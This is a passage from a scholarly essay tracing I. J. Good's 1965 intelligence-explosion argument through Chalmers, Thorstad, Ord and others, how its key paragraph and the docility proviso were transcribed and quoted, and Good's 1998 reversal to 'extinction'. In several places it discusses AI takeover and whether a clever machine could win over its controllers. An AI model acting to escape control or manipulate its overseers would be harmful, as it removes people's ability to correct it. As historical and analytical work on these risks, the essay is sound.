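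His second correction matters much more. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence rises eighteen-fold over the same period, and growth slows. Bostrom's conclusion depends on which scale for intelligence is right, and that cannot be determined from Moore's law.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers used three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Every step of his argument carries the condition "absent defeaters":

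1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. The world will therefore have AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much less dramatic than Bostrom's 18 months. He defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention.

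Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom objected that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it almost never does so elsewhere. Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt about the evolutionary argument to put the brain argument first.

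The second premise rests on the idea of an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. But Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far it has been, as developers have improved their models by using larger networks, more data and better training.

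Good's argument appears only in Chalmers's third premise. Good started with a machine that already far surpassed everyone and relied on his double-cost guess for the earlier steps. Chalmers started with a much less capable machine and had to argue for each stage.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's paragraph lacks this assumption about returns.

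If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the machines after 49 generations are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The total gain then levels off at about 21%.

His defence of the thesis takes only a few sentences. He compared Turing with an average person and argued that a fairly small gap in design ability had made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He also pointed out that the thesis need not hold for ever, only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

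Thorstad made two good objections to the example. It comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it gives no reason to expect the same returns many generations later. It also switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer.

Chalmers partly answered the second point by also stating the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires some ability, such as programming, that grows proportionally as systems use it to build better systems. Gains in that ability must also lead to gains in others, such as skill at science. This version is easier to test, and it describes fairly well what AI companies are trying to do. But improvements must still keep producing proportionate further improvements, and an explosion in programming ability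 might not improve other abilities much.

A philosophy journal, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, published 26 commentaries on the paper. In his reply, Chalmers counted about 15 that supported the idea or leaned towards it, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it outright. He was a little disappointed that nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, pointing out that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum gain for each generation. This keeps the argument valid, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the premise that every generation can achieve the minimum.

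Other objections missed the main issue. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers cannot build machines that solve problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers answered that mice and Einstein might both be limited to problems ordinary computers can solve, which would leave plenty of room for ordinary computers more intelligent than Einstein. Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, since human IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add about 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between mice and people.

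Chalmers declined to define his terms at an earlier talk. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci called this "a pretty grave sin" in philosophy, in a post published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Chalmers does define them in the 2010 paper, but only by comparison with people and mice.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines would choose not to continue creating more intelligent systems. When he raised the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not prevent the development of such AI, for fear that another country would build it first.

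### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad's objections apply to the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He argued that this claim is improbable to begin with and so needs strong evidence. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted population growth to a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but the world now has only a little over eight billion people.

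Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and said that replacing the fisherman does not restock the pond.

He also argued that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If machines could do nine-tenths of the work instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as ever, progress would be only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and chips are approaching physical limits. This is a strong objection to endless growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

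Finally, Thorstad cited evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they appear, because ratings are logarithmic, so each fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. Thorstad challenged his opponents to supply a measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's task measurements are now a reasonable answer, although spending on AI has been growing exponentially too.

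### Replies and newer models

Since 2024, researchers have mostly argued about whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard model. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, does not answer Thorstad by name, but the model includes Thorstad's main objection. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* doubles the number of digital researchers a company can run on the same computers. Then

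d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how well extra researchers add to one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. An explosion is therefore still possible when ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough. The chip figures Thorstad used imply that β is about a fifth of λ, although AI software may not behave like chips.

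*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar condition in a model where AI can become more capable as well as more efficient. An explosion happens if and only if the returns exceed one. This is the proportionality thesis in a form researchers can try to measure.

Ord's formula holds computing power fixed, so the bottleneck objection applies to it. If digital researchers have to wait for experiments, adding more researchers helps little. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two estimates based on data from four AI companies. The question remains open because the first estimate implies that labour can largely replace computing power, while the second, which allows for the growing scale of experiments, implies that it cannot.

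Ord also found a problem with the infinite growth in Bostrom's equation and others like it. In these equations, each improvement starts contributing at once, but in practice a company has to build and train a new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and showed that intelligence cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the delay shrinks rapidly towards zero.

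Such a delay greatly changes Bostrom's example. In the original equation, everything beyond a thousandfold gain happens in about the last 19 hours of the 18 months. If each improvement instead takes three months to arrive, intelligence is only about six times its starting level after 18 months. But the delay only postpones the explosion. After three years, intelligence is more than six billion times its starting level, if nothing else runs out. Thorstad's limits on ideas and resources therefore matter more than the delay.

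Some sceptics say that the self-improvement loop has never appeared. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says that sixty years have produced no evidence for Good's hypothesis, and that every experiment in self-improvement has levelled off after one or two cycles. Epoch AI's tests of models working alone still fit that description fairly well, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, where people are part of the loop, does not.

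### Where Bostrom and Chalmers found the idea

Bostrom most likely came across Good's argument through Vinge and the Extropians. He thanked Hanson, Sandberg and Hal Finney, all regulars on the Extropians list, for comments on his 1998 paper. In August that year he posted his definition of superintelligence to the list (Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*), and a month later he took part in its discussion of Vinge's idea. Vinge had quoted Good's last-invention line in 1993, so Bostrom had probably seen it by the time of that discussion. That would explain why his 2003 paper contains the line and cites Vinge. By 2003 he was also citing Good's paper in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, though he may have known it only from Vinge's quotation.

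Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He felt that he had thought of it himself but suspected that others had influenced him, and he had already come across Moravec's *Mind Children*. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. An invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit led to his paper, which credits Good with the basic argument, though Chalmers probably did not learn it from him.

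Later philosophers have tended to start with both Good and Chalmers. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites Chalmers for his influential defence of the argument and Thorstad among the sceptics. Chalmers has a better claim than Good to have brought the idea to academic philosophy, though Thorstad wrote that Good introduced it to philosophers. Good published it first, but in an annual about computers, and Chalmers thought it went largely unappreciated at the time.

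## Which copies circulated and which sentences were quoted

In an extract from *Superintelligence* on the e-book site Bookmate, Bostrom calls Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion an "oft-quoted passage". Most people who know the argument probably encountered it as a quotation. Some writers who quoted it included Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, while others cut the sentence off just before it.

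### From the 1965 volume to the web

Good's paper is on pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, which Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff edited. For the next 34 years, anyone who wanted the whole text needed that book, a photocopy or an offprint. A few copies reached people in AI. Michie had one for the Villa Serbelloni meeting. Stanford University has one among the papers of the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, though that doesn't show when he got it or whether he read it. In 1993 Vinge must have worked from print or from somebody else's quotation.

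In 1999 Robert J. Bradbury put the full text of Good's paper on his website, in a folder arranged by author. The page's footer names him as "HTML Editor" and lists 13 September as the creation date and 14 November as the date of the last change.

Bradbury, who died in 2011 at the age of 54, tried several technology ventures without much success. He also wrote about ageing, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and enormous computers. Dvorsky (2011) wrote in *Remembering Robert Bradbury* that he was a big part of the transhumanist and Extropian communities. He came up with the "Matrioshka brain", a computer that would use nearly all the energy of a star. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a post to the Extropians list, Bradbury (1999) explained why this would be better than the Jupiter-sized computers that futurists had imagined. He argued that a machine that size would melt if it used all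 of a star's power, and that if it were fairly solid it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He posted this on 6 July, ten weeks before he created the page for Good's paper.

The footer gives no reason for Bradbury's work on the paper, but he also prepared other people's papers for the web. In a publication list shared by the Lifeboat Foundation (2016), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas thanked him for the "painstaking and often tedious" job of coding 25 papers. Dvorsky says that Bradbury's ideas about giant computers influenced Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Kurzweil. Good's full text was therefore easily available to several people who later wrote about him, though nothing shows which copy any of them used.

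Bradbury seems to have scanned the printed pages and corrected the result by hand. In the references, the neuroanatomist D. A. Sholl appears as "Shell, D. 4??", the sort of mistake a scanner makes. Bradbury also left queries in curly brackets, including one about the spelling of "Flery" (the chemist Paul Flory). In Bradbury's copy, the formula for meaning uses S for both a sequence of thoughts and a statement. A pound sign once appears in place of the statement's letter, so Good's printed paper probably used a different form of the letter for each.

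These mistakes are in parts of the paper that people seldom quote, and the famous paragraph was transcribed correctly. The transcription's opening and footer give the dates of Good's talks and drafts, the last of them May 1964, but not where or when the paper first appeared. This is probably why flyingpenguin, a blog that quotes those lines, dates the paper to 1964.

In March 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good was an emeritus professor, reissued three of the paper's 58 pages as a technical report. The report's catalogue record uses the start of his introduction as the abstract. The abstract begins with his claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it doesn't mention the intelligence explosion. If the report reprints the paper's first three pages, it also contains his famous paragraph on the subject, which is on page 33 of the original volume.

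In 2011 a PDF of the whole paper went up on Luke Muehlhauser's website. It uses the text that Bradbury, a member of the Extropians list, had prepared, and it still has the 1999 footer and the unanswered queries. People around the Singularity Institute were still reading this version twelve years later, and nobody had checked the superscript in Good's estimate of the chance of success. The organism.earth page for Good's paper links to another copy, a PDF on the website of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

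### How Vinge joined two passages

The sentences people quote come from different parts of Good's paper. The claim about survival opens the paper on page 31. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the prediction of an intelligence explosion, and the last-invention line with its proviso are on page 33. Good's forecast that the machine would probably be built within the twentieth century is in the conclusions, on page 78.

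Vinge quoted the paragraph as far as "under control", then used an ellipsis to skip 45 pages to the forecast. He ended the forecast with a full stop after "need make", leaving out the reason Good gave in the rest of the sentence, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion.'"

In Vinge's version, the last invention appears twice within a few lines, first with the proviso and then without it, so a reader will naturally assume that the proviso still applies the second time. In the paper, the second mention is on page 78, with nothing nearby to remind the reader of the proviso. The joined passage therefore makes Good look more consistently careful than he was.

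Vinge's original conference text also contains a slip, "any any man", and emphasizes the word "last". A slip like that can show where later writers copied from, but Barrat, Bostrom's 2014 book and the reference sites discussed below don't repeat it. Like Vinge, they leave out Good's citation of three of his earlier works after "left far behind", without marking the gap. This is weak evidence of copying, since most people would drop reference numbers from a quotation.

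The missing citation pointed to Good's 1959 report for IBM, in which he had raised the possibility that machines would exterminate the human race. Readers who had only the quotation could not follow it there. Muehlhauser (2012) went back to the report and quoted its warning.

### Barrat's complaint

In an extract from *Our Final Invention* (2013), published as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat says that two important ideas "almost always get left out" when people quote Good, the opening sentence and the proviso. His own block quotation stops at "need ever make", followed by an ellipsis, but he then restores both and discusses them.

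The table compares his version with those of the main writers and two reference sites, organism.earth and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. It gives the words each attributed to Good, along with Barrat's comments on the passage.

| Quotation | Opening sentence on survival | Last-invention line | Docility proviso | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
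| Vinge, 1993 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, cut short |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2005 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Barrat, 2013 | Yes, in his comments | Yes | Yes, in his comments | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| History of Information | No | Yes | No | No |
| organism.earth | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Barrat was right about the opening sentence, which none of the four best-known writers printed with the paragraph. Bostrom left it out both times he quoted the paragraph.

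Barrat's "almost always" overstates how often the proviso was omitted. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 2005 all cut it, but Vinge had kept it in an essay that circulated widely online and was probably where many readers first saw Good's words. Bostrom restored it in 2014. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, also quotes the whole sentence on a university ethics centre's website. A few lines after "almost always", Barrat himself calls the proviso "frequently omitted", which fits these examples better. A handful of quotations can't give a reliable rate, though. That would require checking the hundreds of works that cite the paper, as well as the popular pages that don't cite it formally.

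The writers who cut the proviso could easily have found it. Bradbury's copy had been free to read since 1999, and Kurzweil and Bostrom both knew Vinge's essay. Perhaps they only wanted the neater ending at "need ever make". Kurzweil and the two reference sites put a full stop there, so their readers cannot tell that the sentence goes on, but Barrat marks the cut with an ellipsis.

These writers have a partial excuse for omitting the proviso, because Good left it out himself when he repeated the claim in his conclusions. The organism.earth page includes both passages and gives the last-invention line without the proviso each time, though only the second matches what Good wrote.

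Paraphrase can remove even more of Good's argument. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin the abstract of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by saying Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter". That description fits Yudkowsky's seed AI better than Good's machine. The abstract is about preventing a catastrophe, but it omits Good's condition about control.

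Barrat objected in his book to cutting the proviso from Good's last-invention line, but a 2017 Roanoke College course page that quotes Good from the book also ends the line at "need ever make". The page does include the opening sentence, and it gives the idea of the proviso in Barrat's words, that "the machine will have to tell us itself".

### How the argument reads with and without each sentence

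Kurzweil's epigraph omits both the opening sentence and the proviso. Without them, the paragraph is an optimistic prediction that machines will keep improving and people can stop inventing.

Good's proviso makes the happy ending depend on the machine being docile, so a reader is likely to ask what happens if it isn't. Vinge took up that question almost at once. Flyingpenguin, which quotes the proviso in full, compares the word "docile" to men's past claims that educated women would be a dangerous challenge, and says people should stop treating intelligence as something to hold back. That objection assumes that the machine would have a claim to freedom, which Good didn't discuss.

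The organism.earth selection, by contrast, makes Good sound keener on the machine than the paper does. It keeps the opening sentence and the forecast but omits the proviso. Readers see Good's claims that human survival depends on the machine, that people won't need to invent anything afterwards, and that somebody will more likely than not build one before 2000.

Both sentences appear in Barrat's discussion and on flyingpenguin. Together, they show Good urging people to hurry towards a machine that they may be able to control only with its help. Haste is dangerous if docility is hard to achieve, but people may have to take that risk if their survival depends on speed. Good doesn't explain in the paper how to weigh the danger against the need for speed. A reader who sees only one of the sentences won't notice that there is a choice to make.

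Barrat explained the opening sentence by saying that Good thought people faced so many complex problems, among them the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, that only better thinking could save them. Those examples are Barrat's. In the paper, Good referred only to problems "created by microbes and men" and didn't say which of them would otherwise finish humanity off. He hardly argued for the claim, which may be one reason so few people repeated it. Another may be that the opening sentence comes two pages before the definition, so a writer who starts quoting at "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined" leaves it out without cutting anything. Good later wanted to change a word in the opening sentence.

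Of the versions after Vinge's in the table, only organism.earth's includes Good's forecast. When Vinge quoted it, it still had several years to come true. By the end of the century it had proved wrong, and leaving it out makes Good look like a better forecaster than he was. But a writer who had read only the start of the paper, or only the famous paragraph, would not have known about the forecast.

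The last-invention line appears in every row, but its wording has changed. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people "need ever make", meaning that they could stop inventing. The headline on Barrat's extract calls it the last thing "we ever invent". Without "need", the line may mean that humanity itself will end, which fits the subtitle of Barrat's book, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*.

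## Good's late pessimism

Good's 1965 paper began, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998 he wrote that "survival" should probably be "extinction". He made the remark in a short autobiographical account that almost nobody saw until Barrat printed a passage from it in *Our Final Invention* in 2013, four years after Good's death.

### How the biography came to light

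The IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 for his work on early computers at Bletchley Park and Manchester. According to Barrat, the society asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. Good wrote a playful one in the third person and sent it in, but no one read it out at the ceremony.

After Good's death, Barrat went to Blacksburg to learn how Good had come up with the intelligence explosion. He asked Leslie Pendleton, who became Good's assistant in 1980 and stayed a close friend for the rest of his life, whether Good had ever talked about it. She said that Good had changed his mind about it, but that she would have to look through his papers before she could say more. On the last day of Barrat's visit, she remembered the occasion and gave him a copy of the biography.

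In the passage Barrat printed, Good quotes his old opening sentence, says those were his words "during the Cold War", and changes "survival" to "extinction". He adds that, because of international competition, people cannot prevent the machines from taking over. Writing about himself in the third person, he says "He thinks we are lemmings", referring to the popular legend that lemmings follow one another over a cliff.

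The passage ends with the remark that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Good was quoting the second paragraph of his 1965 paper, where he used the line to suggest that the first ultraintelligent machine will probably resemble a human brain. It sounds much darker just after "extinction" and "lemmings", and readers who know it only from Barrat's book will probably assume he first wrote it late in life.

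### How far to trust the source

Later quotations of the passage all seem to come from Barrat, and nobody seems to have published the whole document. Barrat also makes mistakes about Good's life. The table compares Barrat's account with *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell 2023), a statistician's study of Good's wartime and classified work, and with the curriculum vitae that Virginia Tech hosted.

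| Detail | Barrat | Zabell and the curriculum vitae |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1915 | 1916 |
| Section at Bletchley Park | Hut 18, working on all the Axis codes | Hut 8, working on the German navy's Enigma |
| Target of the Colossus machines | Enigma | The German army's teleprinter cipher |
| Work on the perceptron for IBM | 1960 | 1958–59 |
| Age on moving to Virginia | 52 | 50 |

Barrat correctly says that Good died at 92, but the birth date he gives, December 1915, would have made Good 93 when he died in April 2009.

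These mistakes, such as the wrong hut number, are all in Barrat's own summaries. He is much more careful when he quotes. His quotations of Good's theory that God sends more coincidences to people who doubt Her, and of Good's comment that neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine, match the interview with Banks. His long quotation about Bowden's objection from the 1965 paper is also accurate. Barrat is therefore a fairly good source for what was written on paper, but a weaker one for what happened at the ceremony, which he must have heard about from Pendleton.

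Good's style offers some further support. In the curriculum vitae, dated 2004, he also switches to the third person, writing of his childhood discoveries that "Good cannot legally prove these statements but he can defend them". Before she found the biography, Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, though Barrat is the only source for this.

Neither of the IEEE Computer Society's two online profiles of Good includes the passage. This is weak evidence against it, because neither profile seems to draw on what Good sent in 1998. The biography on the award page lists no honours after 1990, and the longer profile doesn't mention the award.

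Good's other late interviews neither confirm nor contradict the remark. Banks interviewed him in December 1993, when Good had just turned 77. Good talked about what had provoked him to write the paper and his idea of connecting artificial neurons by radio, and expressed no regret. But Banks did not ask whether the machine would be dangerous, and his next question was about Good's job at the Institute for Defense Analyses. In 2005, when Good complained to Barnes about his neurotic computer, they were discussing whether machines could have personalities.

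The original biography may still turn up. Good numbered nearly everything he wrote, and Virginia Tech's list of his publications even includes a two-page memo on why an octave has twelve semitones. He told Banks that his bound papers ran to 8,932 pages by 1990, with copies in the statistics department and the university library. If he kept binding his papers, the biography may be in a later volume. The Computer Society may also have kept the copy he submitted.

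The passage is very probably genuine. How seriously Good meant it is less certain, since he was writing a playful biography for an awards ceremony. But he had joked in his serious work all his life, so the tone is a weak reason to dismiss it.

### Whether it was a U-turn

Barrat called the remark a "late-in-the-game U-turn". Barrat had always thought of Good as an optimist like Kurzweil, and he had some reason to. Good's 1962 chapter on the social implications of AI, which Barrat quotes, mostly describes problems that would result from the machines' success. Good expected overpopulation once the machines had eliminated disease, and unemployment once they had designed efficient robots. He thought they would need to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the trouble they had caused.

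Barrat's account of the change leaves out that Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in a 1959 report, and had explained in a 1970 article why the power switch would not protect people. Barrat suggests that the crises of the 1960s, including the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy, led Good to the intelligence explosion. But Good had described the explosion by 1959, and he finished the first draft of his paper on the ultraintelligent machine seven months before Kennedy died. Barrat also undercuts his own label earlier in the same chapter, where he credits Good with knowing in 1965 that such machines "could blow up in our faces".

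Good had thought for decades that the machines might wipe people out or take over. He reversed only the paper's opening sentence, by replacing "survival" with "extinction". The original sentence implies that people will die out unless they build the machine early, while the new one implies that they are safe, at least from that danger, if they don't. The two sentences support opposite conclusions about whether to hurry, so "U-turn" is a fair description of that change. Read strictly, the new sentence means only that humanity won't be destroyed without the machine, not that the machine will destroy it. Good was probably not being so exact, and saw that changing the word would turn his confident claim into a warning.

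A fairly small change of belief could have turned the megakeynes calculation against the project, provided it crossed the 50% line. If, for illustration, Good gave the machine a 60% chance of turning out well in 1965 and a 40% chance in 1998, the odds fell from 3 to 2 in favour to 3 to 2 against, a factor of 2.25. That is about 3.5 decibans, the unit he had used at Bletchley Park. Turing had meant one deciban to be about the smallest weight of evidence that a person can notice. Good put numbers on almost everything, but he gave none here, only the word "suspects".

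Good had changed his mind more about whether people could prevent a takeover. His 1970 proposal for an association to discuss the dangers makes sense only if safeguards are possible, but by 1998 he thought people could not stop a takeover because of rivalry between countries. The difficulty he saw earlier was whether the machine would be docile (1965), and then that a clever machine could win over the people in charge of it (1970). If he was right about rivalry, finding a way to control the machine would not be enough, because a country afraid of falling behind might not wait to use it. Vinge had made a similar claim about competition five years earlier, but nothing shows that Good took it from him. Good also didn't say why countries could not agree to hold back.

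His mention of the Cold War may explain the change. According to Zabell, Good spent 20 of the first 26 years after his doctorate outside universities, mostly in defence work, and at GCHQ he apparently worked for a time on VENONA, a secret British and American project to decipher Soviet messages. He told Banks he had returned to government service partly because "the Cold War was heating up". He finished the first draft of the paper six months after the Cuban missile crisis. Someone in that position could easily believe that people would not survive without help from something cleverer. By 1998 the danger of nuclear war seemed smaller but the danger from the machine had not shrunk, so he could have changed the sentence without changing his view of the machine. But he may have mentioned the Cold War only to say that he wrote the sentence a long time ago. And if the end of the Cold War changed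 his mind, it is a little odd that he then blamed international competition.

"Pessimism" may not be quite the right word for Good's view in 1998. He clearly expected people to lose control and perhaps to die out, but we don't know how bad he thought that would be. In 1970 he had preferred a world of unconscious machines to many human societies. Barrat's extract doesn't show whether he still did in 1998, or whether he now expected the machines to be conscious.

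The date of Good's change of mind is also unknown. In 1982 he was still considering building an ultraintelligent machine and asking it to solve the problems of ethics, which suggests that he had not yet given up on controlling such a machine. He could have changed his mind gradually or all at once over the next 16 years.

### How people have used the remark

The remark came out in 2013, too late to influence the optimism or alarm of the writers who did most to spread the argument. The biography was still among Good's papers when Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and when Kurzweil published his book in 2005. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for more than fifteen years by 2013.

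Barrat's book changed that, helped by the science and science fiction site io9, which published the chapter free online in October 2013. The remark has since appeared in teaching material and reference works, usually in Barrat's wording. The 2017 Roanoke College course page includes the line about replacing "survival" with "extinction" and the one about international competition, but it credits the second to Barrat instead of Good. The mistake probably arose because Good wrote about himself in the third person, and "he thinks" looks like a biographer's summary.

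*Existential risk from AI*, an online reference article recent enough to mention that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023, reproduces nearly the whole passage. There it reads as a founder of the idea admitting that he had been too hopeful. The passage is good evidence of what Good thought at 81 but weak evidence about AI, because he reported no new finding about machines and gave competition as his only reason.

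You On AI's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online field guide available by June 2026, interprets the remark more favourably. It says Good "reportedly" wanted to change the word, which is appropriately cautious, though it places this near the end of his life, when he had almost eleven years left. It calls the change "not a rejection of his idea, but its most honest completion". That is a fair description as far as the intelligence explosion is concerned, since Good never withdrew that idea. But he had also claimed that people needed to build the machine soon to survive, and by 1998 he suspected that the opposite was true.
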